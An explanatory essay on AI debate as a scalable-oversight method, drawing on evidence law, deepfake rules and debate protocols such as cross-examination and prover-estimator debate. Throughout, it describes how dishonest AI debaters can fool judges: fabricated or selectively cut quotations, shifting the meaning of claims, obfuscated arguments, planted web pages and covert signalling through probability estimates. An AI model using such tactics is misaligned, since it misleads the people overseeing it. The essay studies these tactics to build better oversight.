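In the New York University experiment, the judge saw verified quotations highlighted in yellow and listed in a panel beside the debate in the order they appeared in the story. The debaters' own prose was not verified. Michael and colleagues left out questions that a reader could answer from one or two sentences, because a single quotation might have settled them.

Khan and colleagues used a program to check quotations automatically. Their AI debaters marked each passage they quoted from the story, and the program labelled it verified if the words matched the text and unverified if they didn't. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations. Weaker debaters were more likely to invent quotations, while stronger ones tended to quote long, genuine passages.

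To find out how much the quotations mattered, Khan and colleagues ran three versions with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. The judge did worst when the debaters could argue but not quote, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It did better when they could do both, and much better when they could only quote. The same was true of consultancy. The online workers in Parrish and colleagues' study had also done best without the arguments. None of the three versions allowed unverified quotations, so the experiment did not measure how much harm forged quotations would do. Khan and colleagues expected that harm to be severe, since a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which its answer was right.

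### Genuine sentences, false impression

The nearest legal equivalent of a verified quotation is authentication, under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. A party who wants jurors to see a document or recording must first offer enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that it is what the party says it is. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the judges and lawyers who draft changes to these rules, calls this a low standard. The text matching used to verify quotations is stricter, but neither check covers what a party leaves out.

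Suppose the police record an interview with the driver in the manslaughter case. The driver says, "I've done seventy down Mill Road. Everyone did, before they put the lights in. On the night of the crash I was doing thirty." At the trial, the prosecutor plays only the first sentence. The recording is genuine, so it passes Rule 901, but the jurors will probably think the driver has admitted to speeding that night.

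Under Rule 106, the rule of completeness, when one party introduces part of a statement, the opponent can insist that the jurors hear any other part that they should, in fairness, consider at the same time. The defence lawyer can therefore have the other two sentences played without waiting for the defence's turn to present evidence. Some courts used to block this because a prosecutor may use a defendant's out-of-court words but the defendant usually may not. Since December 2023, Rule 106 has overridden that objection.

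Verifying quotations does not stop a debater from quoting selectively. When a dishonest debater quotes only the first sentence of a passage, the software confirms the quotation and the judge sees it highlighted in yellow. The honest debater can quote the rest in the next round, but this uses part of its own quotation allowance, and judges sometimes end the debate too soon for it to respond.

Developers could easily add a version of Rule 106 that lets the opponent attach missing text to any quotation before the judge reads it, without using up its own allowance. Software could also show the sentences on either side of every quotation. That would clear up the driver's remark, but not a lie that a character tells on page 2 of a story and the reader discovers on page 20. Only someone who has read both pages can connect them, so a completeness rule needs an informed opponent as much as rebuttal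 does. A consultancy or a one-sided surveillance hearing has no opponent to invoke the rule.

Rule 106 doesn't cover every misleading selection either. If three bystanders thought the car was speeding and five thought it wasn't, the prosecutor may call only the three, and the defence has to find the other five.

### Accurate quotations of false statements

The hidden-story experiments had another advantage that real uses of debate will lack. When the question is about a story, the text settles it. But if the question is whether a company committed fraud and the debaters quote its emails, software can confirm only that the emails contain the quoted words, which may be false. For instance, the reports behind the Carter Page applications were unreliable, but accurate quotations from them would have passed any text-matching test.

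Courts handle this problem partly through the hearsay rule, which restricts the use of out-of-court statements to prove that their contents are true. If a witness testifies that a neighbour said the car was speeding, nobody can ask the neighbour how far away the car was. American courts exclude hearsay unless one of many exceptions applies, such as the one for routine business records.

A debate protocol that copied the hearsay rule would ban most of what is worth quoting, because the judge can rarely question the author of an email. A milder and more practical rule would require each quotation to come with its author, date and intended reader. The opponent could then point out, for example, that a sales director who called a product safe was writing to a customer.

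Rule 403 gives judges a more general power to exclude evidence when a danger such as misleading the jury, unfair prejudice or wasted time substantially outweighs the evidence's value as proof. The advisory committee gives the example of *United States v. Peterson*, in which the defence wanted to demonstrate how easily anyone can fake a text message. The trial judge refused to allow it, and the appeals court agreed, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in that case.

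### Screening what the judge sees

Developers could borrow from these rules by training debaters not to make certain kinds of argument, or by having a screener remove those arguments before the judge sees them.

Courts often can't remove an argument, because jurors may already have heard the evidence when the judge rules against it. The judge can then only tell them to ignore it. Steblay and colleagues combined 48 experiments in a 2006 analysis and found that inadmissible evidence still affected mock jurors' verdicts after such an instruction. Similarly, the AI judges used by Khan and colleagues sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite the instruction not to trust them, so deleting these quotations would be safer than labeling them.

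How well a screener works will depend on how much it has to understand. It can delete an unverified quotation or an attack on the other debater's character without knowing the story. It could also catch the kind of argument in *Peterson* by checking whether a debater who alleges forgery gives a reason specific to the item. Requiring such a reason would be useful because a general warning that anything can be fake gives the judge equal reason to doubt true and false evidence.

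Rule 403 is much harder to apply. To decide that a genuine quotation misleads more than it informs, the screener has to know roughly what the right conclusion is. If developers had a screener they could trust to make that judgment, they could ask it the original question and skip the debate. Courts reduce the difficulty by having the opposing lawyer object and explain the problem, and a screener could likewise rule only on objections. It would then face a narrower question than the judge does, but would still need enough skill to answer it.

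Training debaters to avoid bad arguments doesn't solve this problem, because the developers still need a way to detect the arguments they want to penalise. Any flaw in the detector would encourage debaters to use bad arguments that it misses, which is judge hacking directed at the detector.

### Are the rules right about jurors?

One objection is that evidence law may be a poor guide to what misleads people. The legal system has aims besides truth, and the people who wrote the rules may have been wrong about how jurors think.

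The stated purpose of the federal rules of evidence is "ascertaining the truth and securing a just determination," and they admit relevant evidence unless some other rule excludes it. The legal system pursues most of its other aims outside these rules, for example through time limits on lawsuits. Privileges such as lawyer–client confidentiality sacrifice truth to protect a relationship, so courts interpret them narrowly.

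Some rules have more than one aim, however. In May 2026 the advisory committee voted 7–2 for an amendment that would make it harder to tell jurors about certain past convictions of a defendant who testifies. Its members worried that some convictions are inflammatory and that the threat of exposure deters defendants from testifying. Only the first concern is relevant to AI debate.

That answer does not address the second half of the objection, since rule-makers can aim at truth and still be mistaken about jurors. Hearsay is a good test case, because the usual argument for excluding it is that jurors will give it too much weight. In a 1992 experiment by Miene, Park and Borgida, mock jurors gave second-hand testimony less weight than an eyewitness's account. They were therefore less gullible than the rule implies, although we can't tell from the experiment whether they discounted the testimony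 by the right amount.

Rule-makers have moved towards trusting jurors to use evidence more freely. Under the traditional federal rule, if witnesses contradict their own earlier unsworn statements, jurors may generally use those statements to decide whether to believe the witnesses, but not as evidence of what happened. Few people can keep those two uses separate. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) backed an amendment, scheduled to take effect on December 1, 2026, that would let jurors use such statements for both purposes.

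Evidence law is therefore most useful to debate researchers as a list of hypotheses. They can test each rule by running the same debates with and without it, on questions with known answers, and counting the wrong verdicts. The three-way comparison by Khan and colleagues was in effect such a test, and the most drastic exclusion, a ban on all argument, gave the best results. That ban suits questions that a few passages of a story can answer, but it would be useless for a dispute over whether a program works, where the judge needs someone to explain the flaw.

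### When a machine produces the evidence

Khan and colleagues expect AI debaters to use sources of ground truth other than stories, such as simulators in mathematics and experimental data in physics. Text matching can confirm that a simulator printed a certain number, but the number may still be wrong. Automated tests can also be wrong, and faulty ones distorted an early programming experiment by Elasky and colleagues.

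American evidence rules have a similar gap. Rule 702 requires a human expert's methods to be reliable, but it does not clearly apply when a technician who has no idea how a facial recognition program works reads out its result. According to the advisory committee, the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply either, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

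The committee's proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by holding AI output to the same standard as expert testimony. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department against, and took comments until February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some critics feared the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this," as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports.

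In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule and held it back for more advice. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but in exceptional cases it would allow other proof, such as convincing validation tests. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. Even that may be optimistic. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* later described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules.

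Debate researchers can use the draft without waiting for the courts. In its note, the committee asks whether anyone has validated the system on similar cases, whether its output can be reproduced, and whether the opponent has had access to it. In an AI debate, that would mean measuring a tool's error rate before treating its output as fact, and letting both debaters run it. The committee also suggests warning jurors that machine output can be wrong. But instructions work poorly on jurors and AI judges, so a warning is a weak substitute for measuring the error rate or giving both debaters access.

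### Fabricated recordings

Forgery raises a separate problem, because a fake recording can pass the low standard of Rule 901. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes an Iowa case involving a video of a sexual assault. Police never found the device that recorded it, but the victim recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. The defence lawyer pointed to news about deepfakes (convincing fakes made with AI) but had no evidence that anyone had altered this video. The state's supreme court held that the trial judge was right to admit it.

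The advisory committee's working draft of a new Rule 901(c) would keep that result. A party who alleges that AI fabricated an item would first have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness who recognises the scene would not normally meet that standard, since a good fake can fool the witness too.

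The committee has not approved the draft, partly because so few cases have come up. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey in early 2026 had seen anyone challenge a recording or photograph as a deepfake. The survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged. One judge mentioned a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recording had led to an indictment, though nobody has established that AI produced the recording.

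Better detection may not solve the problem. At the committee's October 2026 meeting, a lawyer from OpenAI predicted that no scientific method would be able to detect AI images, and a product manager from Meta said that people can't tell the output of recent models from authentic material. The current rules leave authenticity to judges and jurors. Three legal scholars argue that this depends on an unstated premise that people can tell real material from fake well enough, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026).

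If courts can't tell from an item's appearance whether it is genuine, they will have to rely on its history. The committee's reporter has proposed a list of eight facts that could support a claim of fabrication, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held the item. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight concern anything a person could see or hear in the item.

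An AI debate over a fixed story avoids these problems because the researchers supply the text. That protection disappears once debaters can bring in web pages, images or test results, any of which a capable model could have produced itself. Developers could restore much of it by having separate software fetch each document and run each test, and by keeping a log that neither debater can edit. The judge would then know where every item came from. But if a debater had planted a false page on the web beforehand, the software would still verify quotations from it as accurate.

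## Cross-examination of witnesses and of copied AI debaters

Software can't settle what a debater meant by its own sentence, though it can confirm where a document came from. Settling what debaters meant became a serious problem for a group at OpenAI that spent the second half of 2019 running debates between people as practice for debates between AI systems. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the problem and a remedy they called cross-examination.

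### A claim with two meanings

The group used short, tricky physics questions, with one debater defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. They wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Early debates fell well short, even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to change the subject. The researchers then made the debaters argue about one small claim at a time, and the dishonest ones began to exploit vague wording instead.

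In one debate, an iceberg with an air bubble inside it floated in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, because ice now fills space below the waterline that the air used to fill. But the displacement of ice and air together stays the same, so the tub doesn't overflow. The dishonest debater could switch between these two meanings, claiming to mean the ice alone if the honest debater denied the increase, and the whole iceberg if the honest debater denied the overflow.

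The honest debater could try to explain this switch, but had only 250 characters and a judge who was new to the subject. The judge could not simply penalise vagueness either, because anyone explaining physics in so little space will be vague.

### Asking an earlier copy

The remedy takes advantage of the fact that developers can save an AI system and run it again later. It works like this:

1. Alice makes a claim, and the system saves a copy of her at that moment.
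2. Later in the debate, Bob picks the claim and writes a question about it, up to 200 characters long.
3. The saved copy answers without knowing what either debater has said since.
4. Bob can put the question to fresh copies several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. The exchange takes the place of one of his arguments.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but suppose Alice says there are five, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob challenges the first figure, she lists 2, 3 and 5, and if he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each list looks fine by itself, so a judge who follows only one challenge won't notice that she has counted 5 twice.

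Bob therefore asks the copy whether each range includes 5. The copy doesn't know which figure he will attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it puts 5 only in the first range, the second figure is wrong, because 7 is the only prime left there. If it puts 5 only in the second range, the first figure is wrong. If it puts 5 in both, Bob can attack the addition. If Alice later switches meanings, Bob can show the judge the contradiction. An evasive answer doesn't help her either, because Bob can show it to the judge whenever she relies on the claim.

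Barnes and colleagues' case for cross-examination was mainly theoretical. They wrote that it seemed to help in practice, but gave no figures. They also had to imitate it, because people can't be copied. In one version, a debater who suspected the opponent of switching meanings could return to the earlier round, make the opponent settle on one, and replay the debate from there. This relied on both players' good faith. Another version, which they had not tested, would use teams of two. One partner would leave the room, later read the debate only as far as the disputed claim, and answer the same question.

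### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, according to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably larger. A problem in NEXP may have an exponentially long solution, like a sudoku grid with more cells than anyone could write down. Suppose Alice claims that such a grid has a solution. Without copies, she can make up each cell when Bob asks about it, to fit her earlier answers. Copies of her saved at the start don't know which other cells Bob has asked about, so they can reliably agree only if Alice settled on a complete grid beforehand. If that grid contains a mistake, Bob can lead the judge to it.

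This argument assumes that the debaters can work out an exponentially long solution and find any mistake in it. It also assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows, so Bob can predict what Alice's copies will say. A reader of the write-up objected that two copies of one model, given opposite sides, might each think only about their own side. Someone replied that both debaters could run on the same internal computations, but conceded that such details were uncertain.

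Training could also be unstable. Alice wants her copies to agree with one another but to surprise Bob, who is a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates lose if they make different moves. Any method that helps teammates match also lets their opponents predict the move. The researchers suspected that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that both sides would stick with. They also found that cross-examination does not solve the problem of a dishonest debater who commits to a long argument whose mistake neither side can locate.

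### Keeping witnesses apart

John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence law, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth." The OpenAI mechanism resembles the separation of witnesses as much as it resembles cross-examination. In the biblical Book of Susanna, two accusers claim to have seen Susanna with a lover under a tree. Daniel questions them separately about which tree it was, and they name different ones.

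American federal courts use the same idea. Under Rule 615 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if a party asks, the judge must send witnesses out of the courtroom so that they can't hear one another testify. The official note to the rule, reprinted in Justia's *2012 US Code*, describes this as a way to discourage and expose "fabrication, inaccuracy, and collusion." The rule now also lets judges forbid people to tell excluded witnesses what others have said. IADC, an association of defence lawyers, points out that the rule has become harder to enforce because witnesses in a famous case can watch the trial on their phones.

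Rule 615 makes an exception for parties to the case, whom judges cannot exclude under the rule, so a defendant can listen to every prosecution witness before testifying. Like a defendant, an AI debater has a stake in the outcome and hears everything. Questioning a saved copy of the debater avoids the problem this exception leaves open, because the debater can follow the whole debate while the copy has not seen the later part.

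### What questioning does to honest witnesses

Wigmore's praise implies that cross-examination brings testimony closer to the truth. Psychologists have tested this on people who were trying to answer correctly, and the results are mostly discouraging.

*Disorder in the courtroom?* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) reviews the experiments on children. In the best-known one, Zajac and Hayne (2003) took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise visit to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked them four yes-or-no questions about it. Eight months after that, the children watched a video of this interview, and then an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, whether right or wrong. The interviewer might say that someone had told the child to claim to have tried on handcuffs.

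Under this pressure, 85% of the children changed at least one answer and 33% changed all four. They were as likely to change right answers as wrong ones, and their final accuracy was no better than guessing. Nine- and ten-year-olds were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to change a right one, but they still changed 43% of their right answers.

Delay and repetition explain only part of this. In another experiment, O'Neill and Zajac (2012) repeated the original questions to some children instead of cross-examining them. These children became less accurate too, but cross-examination reduced accuracy several times as much. When a different adult asked the original questions a week after a cross-examination, accuracy returned to its earlier level, so the children had mostly given in to the questioner rather than lost the memory.

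Adults also change true answers under cross-examination. Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. About four weeks later, the students were cross-examined by a trainee barrister, who knew that the client would benefit if they changed their accounts of four points. Sixteen of the 22 changed at least one, and the accuracy of their statements fell by 26%. Some students had earlier discussed the theft with a partner who, unknown to them, had seen a slightly different video. They were less accurate than the others before the cross-examination, but not after it. The sample was small, and every student was cross-examined, so some of the fall in accuracy may be ordinary forgetting.

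Confusingly worded questions can make witnesses less accurate even when nobody bullies them. Kebbell, Evans and Johnson (2010) showed people a video of an assault and asked some of them questions such as "Is it not true that the woman did not go into the house?" Those people were 41% less accurate than people who were asked simple versions. Two later online experiments, with 151 and 352 adults, compared several types of question and found that a single "not" lowered accuracy but leading questions didn't. People who remembered a detail may not have known whether "yes" or "no" expressed it. They were right more often when they added a few words of explanation to their answers to these negative questions.

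These experiments don't prove Wigmore wrong, because they didn't include liars. Cross-examination could upset honest witnesses and still help a jury if it upset liars much more. It can also correct mistakes. When experienced trial lawyers questioned twelve young children whom an interviewer had misled, many of the children dropped their false beliefs, although the overall improvement was not statistically significant.

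### Honest contradictions

A copied debater avoids several problems that witnesses have. Nobody can coach it between the claim and the question, and it doesn't have months in which to forget. It doesn't get tired or frightened. Unlike a witness, it can also answer the same question ten times without remembering the earlier attempts.

But copying a debater doesn't make a confusing question clear, nor does it guarantee that the model will resist a leading question, which developers would have to test. In the discussion under the OpenAI write-up, a reader proposed a stricter version of the team game, in which a team loses automatically if its two members answer a yes-or-no question differently. The reader then noticed that an opponent could win by asking something so obscure that two honest players would probably disagree, like a subtler version of the puzzle about a tree falling in the forest.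 As with the lawyer's double negative, the contradiction would come from the question rather than from a lie.

Under the original rules, the judge can dismiss a trivial contradiction, which gives an honest debater some protection. But Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that one debater never misleads and to rule against a debater caught misleading. These instructions become dangerous for an honest debater when Bob can choose among ten answers. If an honest copy gives a stray answer to a hard question 10% of the time, Bob has a 65% chance of getting at least one in ten attempts.

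Showing the judge all ten answers would largely solve this problem. One odd answer among ten would look like a slip, while an even split would suggest that Alice never settled on a meaning. The copy should also be free to explain its answers, as the original rules allow. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a version in which a debater erases the opponent's memory of the debate and asks it to commit to whether a statement is true or false. That makes contradictions easier to spot, but it prevents the opponent from explaining its answer, and being able to explain seemed to help human witnesses.

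### Later protocols

Some later proposals kept the copies. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) combined them with tools for inspecting the internal workings of the opponent's earlier versions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) pointed out that copying a language model is easy in practice, because developers only have to remove the later messages from the text it reads.

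One of their protocols also uses copies to draw random numbers that neither side can rig. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two and keeps only the fractional part. The copies can't communicate, so the result is random as long as one of them picks its number at random.

In the same protocol, Alice estimates how likely human raters are to agree with each step of her reasoning, and Bob can challenge an estimate that is too far off. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, showed mathematically that Alice can shift many estimates by amounts too small to lose the debate, and use those shifts to pass on information unrelated to the question. As a partial remedy, they propose looking for errors that persist over several rounds.

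In their 2026 circuit game, Brown-Cohen and colleagues kept the name "cross-examination" but dropped the copies. Alice writes out every step of her argument, and Bob points to one. The written record stops her from changing her meaning later, as the copies were meant to do, but this works only when the argument is short enough to write out in full. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) also uses no copies.

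Nobody appears to have tested the questioning of saved copies on language models. The experiments by Michael, Kenton, Khan and their colleagues, which Li and colleagues list, did not include it. Such a test would be cheap, and it could supply the comparison missing from the research on witnesses. Researchers could put the same questions to copies of honest and dishonest debaters and count how often each kind contradicts itself. If the honest ones did so nearly as often, the judge could learn very little from a contradiction.

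## Obfuscated arguments in AI debate

Cross-examination forces a dishonest debater to commit to one version of an argument, but that version may be so long that nobody can find the mistake in it. The OpenAI group ran into this problem in its physics debates. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls such cases obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is false. The honest debater can only tell the judge that each step has a small chance of being false.

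### How to hide a mistake from yourself

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could make an obfuscated argument about every physics question they were studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each argument branches into smaller and smaller claims, and at the early branches it is unclear which half contains the mistake. There seemed to be no easier way to find it than to look at every claim.

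In one recipe for an obfuscated argument, the debater starts with the answer they have to defend and looks for a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it, defending each of these two statements in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that almost anything follows from them.

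A version in pure logic shows how well this hides the flaw. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement, A, that neither debater can settle, and claims that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false. Bob can't tell which claim to attack without settling A. Alice can split each claim again using new statements that nobody can settle, and exactly one of the four will still be false. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

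### A number that nobody can factor

Barnes and Christiano also gave an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit challenge number made by multiplying two secret primes. Suppose the question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says yes and relies on a primality test, which can quickly show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater says no, picks some number X, and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above X.

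At least one of those claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. A debater who could always tell could find the smaller factor by halving the range about a thousand times, but nobody knows how to factor numbers of this size.

The factors of RSA-2048 are still unknown. On 1 December 2026, *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the question, listed the number as unbroken and estimated that it was about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896, the largest challenge number factored by then. RSA-896 has 896 binary digits, while RSA-2048 has 2,048. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Stephen Weis factored RSA-896 in September with software that Anthropic's Claude had helped to adapt. The job took ten days and used as much computing as a single graphics chip could do in about 30 years.

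Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring. The judge could then treat the opponent's failure to find a mistake in that proof as evidence that it is correct, and give no weight to the honest debater's failure to find a factor. They saw no such helpful difference between the arguments in the physics debates.

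### One bad step in a hundred

Suppose an argument depends on all 100 of its steps, each with a 99% chance of being sound. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. Yet a judge who checks one step at random will find nothing wrong 99% of the time, and a judge who checks ten will find nothing wrong about 90% of the time.

The judge therefore learns very little from checking a few steps. For example, an honest argument might have 100 sound steps, and an obfuscated one 99 sound steps and one flawed step. A judge who is shown one of these arguments, thinks either is equally likely, and finds no flaw in ten random steps should raise the probability that the argument is honest from 50% to only about 53%. To get above 90%, the judge would have to check about 90 steps, which would leave little reason to hold a debate.

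Judges can't easily make up for this by being stricter about each step. If errors are independent, a 100-step argument is 90% likely to hold only if each step is about 99.9% certain. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest physics arguments for comparison, and each already had around 30 claims with less than half of it filled in. The debaters' largest disagreement about any of the final claims was between nearly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

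### Why honest arguments look the same

Many true conclusions need long arguments, so judges who distrusted every long argument to avoid this trap would miss them. An experienced physicist may see the answer quickly using concepts and instincts developed over hundreds of problems. The judge has none of these, so the physicist has to replace each shortcut with a chain of simple steps. The resulting argument may look nothing like the physicist's own reasoning, and the physicist may not quickly see where an error in it would be.

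A dishonest debater can then claim that an honest argument must have a flaw nobody can locate, which is what an honest debater would say about an obfuscated argument. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater defends and the other rejects without identifying a faulty step. Any step the judge checks will be sound if the argument is honest, and almost certainly sound if it is obfuscated. The judge still has to rule against one debater, and courts settle similar stalemates with a burden of proof.

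A reader of the post suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the argument was of this suspicious kind. The reply was that the debater's reasons for thinking so might be hard to defend to a judge. They might just be a feeling, from doing many physics problems, that one way of setting up the problem will get messy and another won't.

The earlier theorems, which showed that debate could solve problems in PSPACE and then in NEXP, avoided the problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA. This much smaller class contains problems for which a debater can write out a whole proof and a judge using random numbers can check it in polynomial time. In practice, they thought judges could trust an argument if it was short enough for the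 debaters to find a single flaw, or so robust that only many flaws could make its conclusion wrong.

This evidence is limited because Barnes and Christiano published examples but did not count how often obfuscation succeeded. No one had systematically tested whether other physicists could find the flaws in the arguments, either.

### Asking a question with a planted answer

One proposed remedy, like cross-examination, uses a fresh copy of the debater. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a version in which Bob multiplies two primes of his own and asks a copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy pretends to know, Bob can expose a false answer because he knows the factors. If it admits that it doesn't know, that casts doubt on Alice's claims to know similar things about RSA-2048.

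The copy might notice that the question was planted and behave differently. For some problems, Bob can't plant an answer, because making up even one question together with its answer is too hard. If the copy says "I don't know," Bob still has to show that his question was about as difficult as the original. In the discussion under the post, the reply on this point conceded that nobody knew how to make the protocol work.

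### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Their main theorem contained an error, which came from the way they had defined one of its conditions. Three new co-authors found and corrected it in a revised version, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

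1. Alice says whether a claim is true or false. Bob gives the probability that it is true. Alice receives a small payment, which is larger on average the more probability Bob gives to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they fit together. He might say, for instance, that exactly one of them is false.
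4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the claim that Alice split. If the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debaters repeat the process with it for higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from that judgment, and whether she had predicted the direction.

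The game is zero-sum, so Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose Alice's claim is true but Bob dishonestly gives it a probability of 20%, and Alice says this is too low. If Bob then gives honest probabilities for the subclaims, they will imply that the claim is true, and Alice will be rewarded for the gap of 80 percentage points. If he keeps lying, Alice picks the subclaim where he is furthest from the truth and continues from there. Eventually Bob has to tell the truth or face the human judge, and by then the stakes are high enough that his loss outweighs everything he gained earlier.

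Suppose Alice falsely claims that a large number is prime. She divides the range where its smallest factor would have to lie into ten intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows from a primality test that a factor exists, but he doesn't know where it is. He says that exactly one interval contains the smallest factor, and gives each a 10% chance. This is consistent with his earlier view that Alice's claim was false, so she gains nothing by comparing the two.

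To gain anything later, she has to say where Bob's 10% is wrong and in which direction. If she picks an interval and says his figure is too high, she will be right nine times out of ten and gain 10 points each time. One time in ten she will lose 90 points, so on average she gains nothing. Bob defeats the argument by admitting what he doesn't know, whereas the original game required him to find the factor.

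### What the theorem guarantees

The first guarantee is that an honest Alice earns at least a certain amount on average, however much computing power Bob has, if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable. An argument is stable, roughly, if small doubts about its subclaims can't overturn its conclusion.

The second guarantee protects the judge from a dishonest Alice. For any strategy she uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to roughly what she would get for honesty, multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. If she lies about one question in ten, her average reward falls by about a tenth. Bob needs more computation than Alice, but he doesn't have to solve problems intractable for both of them. The guarantee holds even if Alice's argument is unstable.

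Both guarantees have practical limits. The second holds on average over many questions, so a particular lie may still be rewarded. The bound on Bob's computation also grows eightfold with each extra subclaim in a split, or about a billionfold for ten subclaims, so Alice has to split claims into only a few parts at a time. The proof describes how to construct a good strategy for Bob, but nobody could carry out the construction because it requires the true answers. Developers would have to hope that training finds a similar strategy.

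Bob also has to know what Alice knows. A commenter on the post announcing the protocol (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025, *Prover-Estimator Debate*) asked what happens if only Alice knows where the flaw is. Irving replied that the theory assumes that the two models are similar and that Bob can see Alice's reasoning or the material she is working from. A much stronger Alice could steer the debate away from flaws that Bob can't see.

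### Which arguments are stable

Suppose each subclaim in an argument has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is stable with parameter ρ (rho) if the conclusion then has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, however the errors coincide. If ρ is small, slight doubt about each subclaim can produce only slight doubt about the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. Suppose 60 of 90 studies favour the drug, so the claim fails only if at least 15 of those 60 are wrong. If Bob dishonestly rejects the claim and spreads his doubt evenly, he still has to give each of the 60 a 25% chance of being wrong. That makes ρ equal to 4. Alice, who knows that the studies are sound, can pick any of them and benefit from the 25-point gap between her probability and Bob's.

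A proof with 100 steps, all of which must hold, fails the stability test. Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each step has a 1% chance of being the wrong one. On that account the conclusion certainly fails, even though he barely doubts any single step, so ρ is 100. If errors were independent, the same 1% doubts would leave the argument a 37% chance of holding, but the definition of stability has to allow for the worst arrangement of errors. Even if every step is sound, Alice can be rewarded for a gap of only one percentage point.

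Instability slows training more when debates have more rounds. Developers have to run a number of debates proportional to ρ<sup>d</sup>, where d is the number of rounds, before the models learn much from the rewards. With three rounds, ρ<sup>d</sup> is 64 if ρ is 4 and a million if ρ is 100.

The protocol therefore rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false. An honest Alice has to find a more stable argument for the same conclusion. To show that a large program works, for example, she might supply enough tests that the program would probably still be sound if a few proved worthless, rather than a line-by-line proof. For mathematics, where a single bad step ruins a proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the debaters write proofs that software can check, and keeping the protocol for less exact claims.

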